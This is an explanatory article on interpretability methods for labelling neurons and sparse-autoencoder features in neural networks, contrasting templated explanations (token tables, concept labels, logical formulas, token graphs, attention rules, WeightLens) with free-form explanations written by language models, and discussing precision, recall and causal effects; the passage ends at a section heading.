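# Templated and free-form explanations of neurons and features

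## What an explanation of a neuron or feature is made from

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs. Much of this work is labelling. A language model contains thousands or millions of internal units and learns what each one responds to during training, so researchers label the units afterwards with short descriptions, such as "legal clauses", which they call explanations. For OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI conceded that the vast majority of these explanations scored poorly.

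A templated explanation has a fixed form, and a program fills its slots with measurements. A free-form explanation is ordinary prose, usually written by a language model that has seen examples of the unit firing. Structured languages, in which a model writes within a defined grammar, lie between the two. Templated and free-form explanations start from much the same data.

### Neurons, features and activations

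A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer, and ends with a score for every possible next token. A neuron is roughly one entry in one of those lists. Each layer contains a small network that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) defines a neuron more exactly as one column of the first matrix together with the non-linear function. The number a neuron produces at a given token is its activation, and the neuron fires when that number is positive.

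Many neurons are hard to describe briefly because they are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own weighted combination of neurons. If so, it is better to label the combinations than the individual neurons. Researchers treat each such combination, which is a direction in the model's internal state, as a single unit called a feature.

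The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite the model's internal state as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the standard version in two lines, where x is the internal state at one token:

z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

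The first line is the encoder, which turns x into a much longer list z, with the ReLU function replacing every negative entry with zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation of x from z. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and large values in z, so that most entries end up at zero. Entry i of z is the activation of feature i, and column i of W_dec is the direction that feature adds to the state. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. In the SAEs labelled in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025), fewer than 60 features were active at a time. Transcoders, which are sparse replacements for one layer of a model, also have features, and the same methods of explanation apply to them.

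### What the record holds

An explanation of a unit is based on statistics, which researchers collect by running the model over a large body of text and recording the unit's activation at every token. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens. In one of their SAEs, with 131,000 features, 15% of the features never fired on this sample. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. The statistics therefore describe a unit's behaviour on one sample of text, and might be different on another.

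Most records contain these items:

- **Top-activating excerpts:** the passages on which the unit responded most strongly.
- **Activations per token:** the unit's value at each token of a passage, which shows where in the passage it fired.
- **Firing rate:** the share of all tokens on which the unit was active, often under the name "activation density".
- **Promoted tokens:** the output tokens that a feature makes more likely when it is active, usually next to a list of those it makes less likely.

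A researcher can estimate which tokens a feature promotes without running any text through the model. The model's last step multiplies its internal state by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The researcher applies the same step to the feature's decoder direction and takes the tokens with the highest scores. This is only an estimate of the feature's effect because it skips every layer between the feature and the output. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, also used a more direct method. They set the feature to a high value while the model processed 32 random prompts, and recorded which tokens' logits changed most.

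The largest public collection of such records in common use is Neuronpedia, an open-source platform. It offers search over 50 million features and vectors, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* lists a further 8.6 million neurons from ten models. One example is the record for feature 2488 in a 3,072-feature SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Across 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens of web text, the feature was active on 0.381% of tokens, or roughly 12,000. Its promoted tokens include "bothering", "raining", "breathing" and "smoking", each with a score, and its suppressed tokens are mostly fragments such as "ammy" and "ighth". The explanation at the top of the record, written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, is "instances of the word 'stop' or its variations".

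That line is the only part of the entry that required interpretation, and the model that writes such a line, called the explainer, may receive very little information. In one Neuronpedia setting, the explainer receives 24 tokens around each peak, the peak token itself, and the ten most promoted tokens.

### One feature, described twice

A narrower relative of this feature is a standard example in the field. In the full paper behind OpenAI's announcement, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) credit Leo Gao with discovering a "don't stop" neuron and with first noticing that explanations were too broad. Gao and colleagues later described it as firing at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". In a 2024 post, the research group EleutherAI described it as a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", which is the version used here.

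Suppose its record holds twenty top-activating excerpts (the counts are invented). The peak token is "stop" in all twenty, and the word before it is "don't" in twelve and "won't" in eight. The feature fires on 0.01% of tokens and promotes "anymore" and "nor". A templated explanation might read:

> Strongest on: stop (20 of 20). Preceded by: don't (12), won't (8). Fires on 0.01% of tokens. Promotes: anymore, nor.

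A language model with the same record might write:

> The word "stop" in negative statements, expressing determination to carry on, which helps the model keep an encouraging tone.

| Part of the explanation | Can a reader check it against the record? |
|---|---|
| Templated: strongest on "stop" (20 of 20) | Yes, by counting |
| Templated: preceded by "don't" (12), "won't" (8) | Yes, by counting |
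| Templated: fires on 0.01% of tokens | Yes, from the activations per token |
| Templated: promotes "anymore", "nor" | Yes, by repeating the calculation from the weights |
| Free-form: the word "stop" | Yes, for the stored excerpts |
| Free-form: in negative statements | In part: all twenty excerpts are negative, but none has "never stop" or "can't stop" |
| Free-form: expressing determination to carry on | In part: a reader can judge each excerpt, and "the rain won't stop" would count against it |
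| Free-form: helps the model keep an encouraging tone | No: nothing in the record measures tone |

The template does well in this table partly because its slots only repeat the record, so it doesn't cover "can't stop". The phrase "in negative statements" is a guess about text outside the record. Such guesses can be right, as in Gao and colleagues' version of the example, where the feature does fire after "can't". But only an experiment on the model's output could support the remark about tone.

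### Too broad and too narrow

An explanation that reaches beyond the record can go wrong by covering too much or too little. Two standard measures keep these errors apart. Precision is the share of the inputs an explanation covers on which the unit activates. Recall is the share of the inputs on which the unit activates that the explanation covers. For a set of inputs, let a be 1 where the unit fires and 0 elsewhere, and let c be 1 where the explanation applies and 0 elsewhere. Then:

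precision = (number of inputs with a = 1 and c = 1) / (number with c = 1)

recall = (number of inputs with a = 1 and c = 1) / (number with a = 1)

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the difference with a "pets" neuron, which fires only on dogs and cats. The test set has six pictures: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision |
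|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

"Animal" has perfect recall because it covers all three pictures that make the neuron fire, but it also covers the bear, the monkey and the flamingo, which don't. "Dog" has perfect precision because it covers no picture on which the neuron is silent, but it leaves out the cat. A wrong explanation can therefore get a perfect score if only one of the two is measured.

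The "stop" feature behaves the same way. Suppose a text contains "stop" a hundred times, including six times after "don't", four times after "won't" and five times after "never". The explanation "the word stop" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.1. "Stop after don't" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6. The free-form phrase about negative statements covers all ten cases where the feature activates, but also the five cases of "never stop", where it does not activate, so its recall is 1 and its precision is 10/15, or 0.67.

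The stored top-activating excerpts can expose only one of the two errors, because they were selected as cases where the unit fired. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that the common practice of showing people such inputs and asking whether the explanation fits measures only recall. "Animal" would pass that test. Catching its error requires finding inputs that the explanation covers and checking whether the unit fires on them. Gao and colleagues called precision "extremely expensive to evaluate" when GPT-4 has to apply the explanation to each input. Several scores, including the simulation score, are meant to measure an explanation's quality, and they differ in how much weight they give to each error.

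Both measures also need a cut-off for what counts as firing. Zero is a natural choice for SAE features, since they are inactive on nearly every token. Paulo and colleagues argue that a good explanation of such a feature should work as a yes-or-no classifier, because guessing either zero or the feature's average strength already captures most of the variation. Neurons have no obvious cut-off, and researchers often count only some top percentage of activations.

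### What makes a unit fire, and what its firing does

Precision and recall concern the input side, meaning which text turns the unit on. An explanation can also concern the output side, meaning what the model does differently once the unit is on. Readers easily confuse the two. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) separates two readings of a claim that a neuron stands for some concept. The first is that the neuron fires on all and only the inputs that refer to the concept. The explanation has perfect precision if the neuron fires on all of those inputs, and perfect recall if it fires only on them. The second is that the neuron is a causal link in how the model handles the concept, which is a claim about what would happen if someone changed the neuron's value.

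Knowing what makes a neuron fire may not show what its firing does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or adding one to a count of sentences, and the top excerpts would look the same either way. In other cases, the effect is easier to describe than the trigger. EleutherAI found a feature in the small model Pythia that fires on assorted function words and punctuation marks, with no visible pattern. The tokens it promoted were "her", "she", "herself" and their variants, and the group settled on the explanation that it promotes gendered pronouns. Sometimes a description needs both the trigger and the effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business and competition, and whose activation pushes the model towards the concept of war. These suggest trade wars and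 bidding wars only when taken together.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how the two roles are distributed, using 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. Their input score is the share of a feature's strongest trigger tokens that are also among its top twenty promoted tokens. Their output score measures how far steering with the feature (raising its activation by hand) on a neutral prompt makes the model favour those promoted tokens. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it did nothing at moderate strength, and at high strength produced "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Features rarely scored high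 on both. Input scores were high in the first half of the network and output scores in the last third, while features in between tended to score low on both.

The promoted tokens in the record can show something that a label based on input leaves out. On Neuronpedia, a feature in layer 5 of GPT-2 small is labelled "verbs related to stopping or preventing actions" by GPT-3.5 Turbo and "expressions related to cessation or interruption" by GPT-4o mini. Neither label includes negation, but the promoted tokens include "anymore", "nor", "anybody" and "whatsoever", which English uses mostly after a negative. The general "stop" feature from layer 8 instead promotes "bothering" and "smoking", words that follow a plain "stop". This is only a hint, and such lists are noisy. A similar entry has "anymore" and "nor" at the top, but "natureconservancy" and "elbows" further down.

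When the tokens on a feature's list form a coherent cluster, the list usually reflects a real effect, at least on prompts where the feature is strongly active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tested features with such clusters, which made up about a quarter of the features in Gemma 2 under the cut-offs they chose. They set each feature to zero on the prompt that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. The median change in each layer was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for comparison features without a coherent cluster.

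A feature's effect on the output can vary from one prompt to the next. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes across the whole vocabulary. Few features shifted the output in one consistent direction. Features tied to stored facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, though these were usually spread over several directions. Features tied to operations such as copying an earlier word had scattered effects, as one would expect, since the token such a feature helps to produce depends on the words in the prompt. No fixed list of promoted tokens could correctly explain a feature of this kind, so an output explanation would have to describe the operation.

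## Templates filled from statistics and weights

The simplest template is a table with one row for each token. A program fills each row with the unit's average activation over every occurrence of that token in the stored text. In the earlier example of a text with a hundred occurrences of "stop", suppose the feature's activation is 8 on the ten after "don't" or "won't" and zero on the other ninety. The row for "stop" is then 0.8. Anyone can check this number by recomputing the average, but it doesn't match any actual occurrence of the word, because the activation is always either 8 or zero. If the table stores the highest activation instead of the mean, the row is 8, which is correct for only ten of the hundred occurrences.

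In *Neuron to Graph* (2023), Foote, Nanda and colleagues tested tables of highest activations on a small language model with six layers of 3,072 neurons each. They built each neuron's table from ten of its top-activating excerpts and used it to predict where the neuron would fire in ten others, counting any activation above half the neuron's maximum as firing. In the first layer, the tables had an average recall of 0.89 but a precision of only 0.45, and by the last layer precision had fallen to 0.20. They also tried tables that stored each token together with the five tokens before it. Precision in the first layer rose to 0.97, but recall fell to 0.13, because the same six tokens seldom occur twice in the same order. A useful template needs enough context to exclude false matches such as "never stop", but not so much that it fits only the text it came from.

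### Labels chosen from a list

Image models have no tokens to list, so researchers took a vocabulary from annotated photographs. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had marked where each concept appears, mostly pixel by pixel. Its list of concepts included 468 scenes, 584 objects, 234 parts of objects, 32 materials, 47 textures and 11 colours. A unit's explanation is the concept on this list that fits it best.

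A unit in an image-recognition network produces a map of activations, with one value for each location in the picture. Bau and colleagues set a threshold for each unit, which its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of locations across the whole collection. Let M be the region of an image where unit k is above its threshold, and L the region that people marked as concept c. The score is the "intersection over union", summed over the images:

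IoU(k, c) = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

A program scores how much a unit's most active regions overlap with each concept on a list, and keeps the concept with the highest score. If that score is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. The label "lamp" therefore means that the unit passed this threshold and that its most active regions overlap with lamps more than with anything else on the list.

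The score penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. In terms of the two measures from the previous section, 1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1. By this formula, a label with equal precision and recall passes when both are about 0.08, so the cut-off is lenient. Bau and colleagues mainly wanted to compare whole networks, and found that the ranking hardly changed with the cut-off, but a label that barely passes is nearly useless to a reader who wants to know what one unit does.

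They also had paid raters check the labels. For each unit, the raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and said whether a phrase described most of them. Among units that people had found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the highest layer and 37% in the lowest, compared with 91% and 82% for labels written by people. This was a test of recall, since the raters saw only regions where the unit was active. Another experiment addressed the concern that a long enough list of concepts will match any set of units. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units of one layer with random combinations of them, which preserved the layer's information, and the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%.

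All of this concerns the inputs a unit responds to. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that a unit's overlap with a concept does not show whether removing the unit would change how the network handles that concept.

A recent use of the same method shows that the objection matters in practice. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, labelled SAE features in Stable Diffusion, which generates a picture by removing noise over many steps. Automatic tools found and outlined the objects in each finished picture, and a feature received an object's name if its active region overlapped enough with the outline. Tinaz and colleagues preferred this to summaries by a language model, because a language model can name objects that are not there and costs too much to run on many images.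 They then raised the features for an object in one quarter of the picture and suppressed them elsewhere. At the first step of generation, this put the object in the intended quarter 80% of the time. By the last step, the features' active regions matched the finished picture more closely, so the labels were accurate about where the features fired, but the object ended up in the intended quarter only 23% of the time, which is no better than chance.

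### Logical formulas over the labels

A single label often fits a unit poorly because the unit responds to several things, or to only one variety of a thing. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, kept the annotated images and the overlap score but let a program join labels with AND, OR and NOT. One unit got the formula "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", which means that the unit should be strongly active at every location in every image where the formula is true, and nowhere else.

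Mu and Andreas used beam search because there are too many possible formulas to try them all. The program scores all single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then extends each of these by one more concept in every allowed way, scores the results, and again keeps the ten best. With 1,105 concepts, each round of extension scores tens of thousands of candidates. The search stops at a maximum length, usually ten concepts.

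The average IoU for the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an image classifier rose from 0.059 with single labels to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten labels. This is a 68% improvement, but 0.099 is still low, equivalent to a precision and recall of about 0.18 each. Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best score on the images used for the search, so part of the gain may come from chance patterns in those images.

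The gain was sometimes informative. One unit had the single label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its length-ten formula joined bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several similar places, excluded football fields and railings, and scored 0.17. Mu and Andreas interpreted the unit as a detector for sports fields other than football fields. They inspected 128 units in this way and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things.

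Formulas can also be used to make predictions, which is a better check than the score. The unit for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the classification "swimming hole". When Mu and Andreas coloured the water in a picture blue, the classifier switched to "grotto", and so did several other networks. In a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, they found a neuron whose formula consisted mainly of "the second sentence contains 'nobody'". They changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the model wrongly reported a contradiction. Mu and Andreas selected these examples, and they warn against treating their formulas as causal proof.

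Beam search can miss the best formula, because a good combination may start from a concept that didn't make the top ten. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) introduced a search that always finds the best one. On the simplest of three sets of problems, it took 0.08 seconds per unit, while ordinary beam search took 2.8. On the hardest set, ordinary beam search took more than an hour and a half per unit. The paper also found that beam search has more trouble finding the best formula when the explanation must cover a wider range of activations, not just the peaks.

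### Graphs of token patterns

For language models, Foote and colleagues designed a template that adds context to the token table only where the neuron needs it. The result is a graph of tokens, and each path through it is a short pattern that makes the neuron fire. A program builds it in four steps from the top-activating excerpts:

1. **Pruning.** It finds the token with the highest activation, then adds earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value. The rest of the excerpt is discarded.
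2. **Measuring importance.** It replaces each remaining token with a blank and records how far the activation falls.
3. **Substitution.** A small language model suggests other words for the important positions. The program runs each new version through the network and keeps those with at least half the activation.
4. **Building the graph.** It stores each pattern backwards from the peak token. Important tokens appear by name, and the others become wildcards that match anything.

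In the "stop" example, the third step might suggest "can't stop" and "never stop". The program would keep whichever made the neuron fire, even if neither appeared in the stored excerpts. Like the phrase "in negative statements", the graph can therefore cover new text, but only text that the program has tested on the network.

To check a graph, a program applies it to unseen text. It looks for each token among the peak tokens, reads backwards to see whether the context fits a path, and returns the stored activation if it does. In the first layer of the six-layer model, the graphs had a precision of 0.67 and a recall of 0.84, which is much better precision than the token tables and only slightly lower recall. In the last layer, precision was 0.38 and recall 0.68. The test excerpts came from each neuron's top twenty, so these figures may overstate how well the graphs work on ordinary text.

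Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in about 48 hours on one graphics card. Because a graph is a data structure, a program can search and compare graphs, which is harder with sentences. They searched for graphs in which the same token occurred both as context and as peak, and found a neuron that fires on almost any repeated sequence. They also compared all the graphs and found 60 pairs of near-identical neurons. Polysemantic neurons often had graphs in separate pieces, such as one with a Dutch phrase, an English phrase and a Swedish phrase.

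Foote and colleagues tested the method only on a SoLU model, which has an uncommon design that discourages neurons in the same layer from firing together. They say the method also applies to ordinary models, but they expect it to capture less there because ordinary neurons are more often polysemantic. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), however, write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that it works only for SoLU models.

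### Rules for attention features

A graph shows which words matter to a neuron but not how the network computes their effect. In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) used the mechanism itself to derive rules for features in the attention layers of GPT-2 small. These layers move information between tokens. At each token, a component called an attention head gives that token and all earlier ones weights that add up to one, then collects information from each in proportion to its weight.

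Friedman and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of each head, then asked which input features would turn on a given output feature u. Two numbers computed from the weights answer this:

value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Here d_k and d_q are the directions of two input features, and the W matrices belong to the head. The value score measures how strongly feature k raises the output feature u when the head attends to k. The attention score measures how strongly a token with feature q attends to an earlier token with feature k. If both scores are high, they give the skip-gram rule [k] … [q] → u, meaning that u should fire on q whenever k occurred earlier. One feature in the first layer has the rule [If] … [then], which fits the sentences that activate it most.

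A large dictionary of features has hundreds of millions of possible pairs. The program takes the 100 choices of k with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, then ranks these 10,000 pairs, either by multiplying the two scores or by measuring each pair's influence on a small sample of text. The explanation is a list of rules joined by "or". Most features needed around 100 rules for a good description. Features in later layers needed more, and the rules still fitted them less well. Friedman and colleagues tested the rules on the strongest activating passages and on random passages where the feature was silent. They concede that this favours recall, because random passages are rarely similar enough to activating ones to show that a rule is too broad.

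The mechanism also produces absence rules, which describe what keeps a feature from firing. One feature fires on "com" after "://", at the end of a web address, but not if the address contains "twitter". The value score of "twitter" is close to zero (−0.007), so the word barely lowers the feature's activation directly. But it has a higher attention score than "://", and because attention weights add up to one, it takes attention away from "://". Most features had at least one possible distractor of this kind, including more than a quarter of those in the first layer. To confirm the effect, Friedman and colleagues inserted distractor words at the start of passages that activated a feature. The activation fell, and each extra copy lowered it further.

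Top-activating excerpts can hardly show which words stop a feature from activating. Those words will be missing from the passages where the feature is strongest, so neither a person nor a language model reading the passages has any reason to think of them. Friedman and colleagues also found a few counting rules, such as a feature that responds more strongly when "games" has appeared several times.

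### WeightLens

The most developed recent template is WeightLens, which needs neither a dataset nor an explainer. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, built it for transcoder features. Each has an encoder vector (f_enc) for reading the model's internal state and a decoder vector (f_dec) for writing to it. The contribution of an earlier feature i′ to a later feature i at a given token is roughly:

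activation of i′ × (f_dec(i′) · f_enc(i))

The first factor depends on the text. The second is a fixed number, which a program can read from the weights once and for all. Most of these fixed connections are noise, so WeightLens keeps only the extreme ones. It measures extremeness by the z-score, the number of standard deviations by which a value exceeds the average. The procedure runs from the first layer to the last:

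1. **Projection onto the vocabulary.** The program multiplies the feature's encoder vector by the model's table of token embeddings, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. Tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2, or 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, become candidates for what turns the feature on. A similar projection of the decoder vector gives promoted tokens.
2. **Inheritance.** It compares the encoder vector with the decoder vectors of all features in earlier layers. Where the connection has a z-score above 3, the tokens in the earlier feature's description become candidates too.
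3. **Validation.** It runs each candidate through the model by itself, with no surrounding text, and keeps only those that activate the feature.
4. **Lemmatization.** A standard language tool merges forms of the same word, such as "prepare" and "preparing", into one entry. A language model would otherwise do this tidying.

The final description is a list of tokens that each activate the feature on their own. Anyone with the model can check this by repeating the third step. The promoted tokens have no similar check, so they are optional.

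A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on variants of "all" shows why the method needs inheritance. The top tokens in its own vocabulary projection are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it is very strongly connected to a layer 18 feature whose projection gives "All", "all" and "ALL", and it inherits these tokens. On the prompt "The team completed all", the layer 18 feature was one of the two largest contributors to the layer 20 feature's activation, so the connection in the weights was active in practice.

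Validation is just as necessary. A feature in layer 21 fires mainly on insects that live on plants, especially larvae, but one of its strongest connections is to a feature for questions and FAQ pages. Without validation, a mistake in this feature's explanation would carry over to the explanations of every later feature connected to it.

WeightLens found at least one validated token for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Golimblevskaia and colleagues scored descriptions of about 250 features in each of ten Gemma layers. They compared WeightLens with the explanations on Neuronpedia and with MaxAct*, a method in which a language model reads 15 passages sampled from the thousand that activate a feature most strongly. Clarity measures how well new text written to fit the description activates the feature. Responsiveness measures how much more strongly the feature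 fires on existing text that fits the description than on other text. Purity measures how far the feature's firing is confined to text that fits. The table gives averages over the ten layers.

| Description | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens plus promoted tokens, rewritten by GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Neuronpedia | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
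| MaxAct* | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

WeightLens had the best clarity of the three methods in every layer, as one would expect, since it keeps only tokens that have already activated the feature. Its advantage in responsiveness was small and appeared only from layer 12 onwards. Its purity was lower than that of both other methods in all ten layers, which means that the features also fired on a good deal of text that its token lists left out. Rewriting by a language model made little difference, and adding the promoted tokens without rewriting lowered average clarity to 0.56. A fourth measure, which tests whether changing the feature's activation alters the output as described, was close to zero for every method in most layers.

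These scores probably come from features that suit WeightLens, because a feature with no validated tokens has no description to score. In layer 12, the Neuronpedia explanations averaged 0.28 for clarity in this comparison but 0.14 in another that Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran on the same layer. They also report that where WeightLens fails, explanations based on activations also tend to do badly. An empty result is therefore a useful sign that a feature is hard to describe by any of these methods.

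### Where templates fall short

Features that depend on context are the largest gap. WeightLens tests tokens in isolation, so it misses any feature that needs more than one token to fire. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Gemma fires on Python code that draws plots. WeightLens found the token "receptor", which does activate it. It also found a strong connection to an earlier feature for "plots" and "plotted", but dropped those words because they don't activate the layer 3 feature by themselves. The remaining description is correct but doesn't indicate that the feature is related to plotting.

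The problem is worst in the middle of the network. Layer 12 of Gemma has few features with validated tokens, and many of the others respond to very specific circumstances. One fires on references to particular things that the text has named or marked with words like "the", "this" or "former". For such features, Golimblevskaia and colleagues built a companion method called CircuitLens. It traces the tokens that contributed to the activation and passes them to a language model to describe.

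Some features may have no description in terms of tokens. Liu and Deng looked in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 for features that direct attention in the next layer, either by influencing what a token attends to or by attracting attention from later tokens. Removing features of the first kind, which they identified from the weights, typically changed the attention pattern 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing similar features that they had not identified this way. To describe this role, a template would need a slot for it, which a list of words doesn't have.

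Templates that choose from a list have a related problem, because they can't express a concept that isn't on the list. Mu and Andreas found a unit with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". These objects have no obvious connection, but the pictures all contain vertical rails. Nobody had annotated vertical rails, so the program listed objects that have them. For the same reason, a low score may mean that the unit responds to nothing coherent, or that it responds to something coherent that the annotators left out. Bau and colleagues acknowledged this about their own list. Tools that recognise objects without a fixed list, such as those Tinaz and colleagues used, miss fewer concepts, but they still mostly find objects.

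A language model's vocabulary has an entry for almost every common word, but not for general ideas. Friedman and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature whose rules pair "vehicle", "vehicles" and "truck" with later words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat". A reader quickly sees that the feature is about cars and driving, but the rules don't include that category, and the reader can't tell from them whether "motorbike … helmet" would also count. Semantic regexes, a restricted language in which a model writes patterns, have slots for such categories.

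A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron represents a coherent idea. One neuron in Mu and Andreas's sentence model had an IoU of 0.586, several times higher than in most of their examples. Its formula is true when the first sentence contains a noun and the second does not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Mu and Andreas marked the neuron "unclear". Nearly every first sentence contains a noun, so the formula probably scores well just because it and the neuron both cover a large share of the data.

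Finally, a statistic describes only the text or images it was computed from. Foote and colleagues cite earlier work on an "interpretability illusion", in which neurons that seemed to respond to one concept in one dataset responded to a different concept in another. Token tables and overlap labels are fully open to this error. WeightLens is less so, because a validated token activates the feature whatever the dataset, but its weights include connections between features that rarely or never fire on the same text. An earlier method tried to correct for this by giving more weight to connections between features that often fire together. Golimblevskaia and colleagues point out that the corrected connections can differ greatly from the original ones and depend on the text used to count how often features fire together.

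## Free-form explanations written by a language model

In a free-form explanation, a language model describes a unit in a sentence based on some of the unit's excerpts. The sentence can state an idea, such as driving, that a reader would have to infer from a list of rules pairing "vehicle" and "truck" with "cruise". In July 2024, EleutherAI estimated that GPT-4o mini could explain a million features for only about $160. The explanation depends heavily on which excerpts the model receives, and somewhat on their layout.

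### From labels to phrases

Researchers used free text to explain image networks before they used it to explain language models. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, wanted to describe units such as one that responds to patches of grass near animals, but not to other grass. No single label can express this. It is also hard to express as a logical formula, because AND, OR and NOT apply to one location at a time and cannot express "near".

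Their method, MILAN, starts from the 15 images on which a unit responds most strongly, with the most active regions marked. To learn how people describe such sets of regions, Hernandez and colleagues collected captions for 20,000 units from seven vision models. Three people looked at each set and wrote down what the regions had in common. The captions served to train two models. A captioning model estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the set E with the phrase d. A text-only model estimates p(d), the probability that a person would use the phrase for any unit at all. MILAN chooses the phrase with the highest value of:

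log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours phrases specific to the unit by lowering the score of phrases that people use for many units. Suppose the captioning model gives "animals" a probability of 0.05 and "grass near animals" 0.03 (the numbers are invented). The first term alone would favour "animals". But people use "animals" often (p(d) = 0.02) and "grass near animals" almost never (p(d) = 0.00001). With λ at 0.2, the value that Hernandez and colleagues used, "animals" scores −2.2 and "grass near animals" scores −1.2, so the formula selects the longer phrase. With λ at 1, the formula also penalises ordinary words such as "the" and tends to produce clumsy phrases. MILAN therefore gives the second term a small weight and applies the formula only to the 50 or so phrases that the captioning model rates as likely.

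To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues compared its phrases with human captions for networks left out of its training data. They used BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning. MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on four networks, and the captioning model without the second term scored between 0.27 and 0.34. Network Dissection's single labels scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and logical formulas scored no more than 0.03. The test favors MILAN because it learned from captions of the same kind, while a formula such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" reads nothing like a caption, even when it is accurate. Hernandez and colleagues call the test a sanity check, not direct evidence that MILAN is reliable. MILAN's failures included describing brass instruments as noodle dishes and leaving cupcakes out of its description of a unit for dog faces and cupcakes.

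### One pass through the explainer

General-purpose language models made special training on captions unnecessary. The procedure that OpenAI introduced for GPT-2 in 2023 is still the basis of most later ones. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe it in detail:

1. **Running the text.** A program ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens, taken from GPT-2's training data, through the model and recorded each neuron's activation at each token.
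2. **Selecting excerpts.** For each neuron, it kept the five excerpts with the highest activation at any one token.
3. **Formatting.** It wrote out the excerpts together with the activations, on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. **Prompting.** GPT-4 received these after a few worked examples, in which other excerpts came with a good explanation.
5. **Receiving the sentence.** GPT-4 returned a short description, which became the neuron's explanation.

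The explainer has one attempt and can't get more excerpts or test its own sentences on the network. This is the main criticism in *SAGE* and other work that gives the task to agents that test their explanations (*SAGE*, 2025).

The instructions in the prompt also affect the explanation. Paulo and colleagues tell the explainer to be concise, to summarise the pattern instead of listing important tokens, and to ignore uninformative examples. They also tell it not to list several possible explanations. These instructions produce readable sentences but discourage the explainer from reporting exceptions. If a neuron responds to both academic citations and Korean text, the explainer has to omit one or use a phrase vague enough to cover both.

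More elaborate prompts have helped little. EleutherAI asked the explainer to reason step by step, and also gave it activations and promoted tokens. Scores did not improve significantly, and the explainer tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vaguer explanations. Paulo and colleagues dropped step-by-step reasoning for their main experiments because it took more compute without making the explanations significantly better.

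### Two ways to lay out an excerpt

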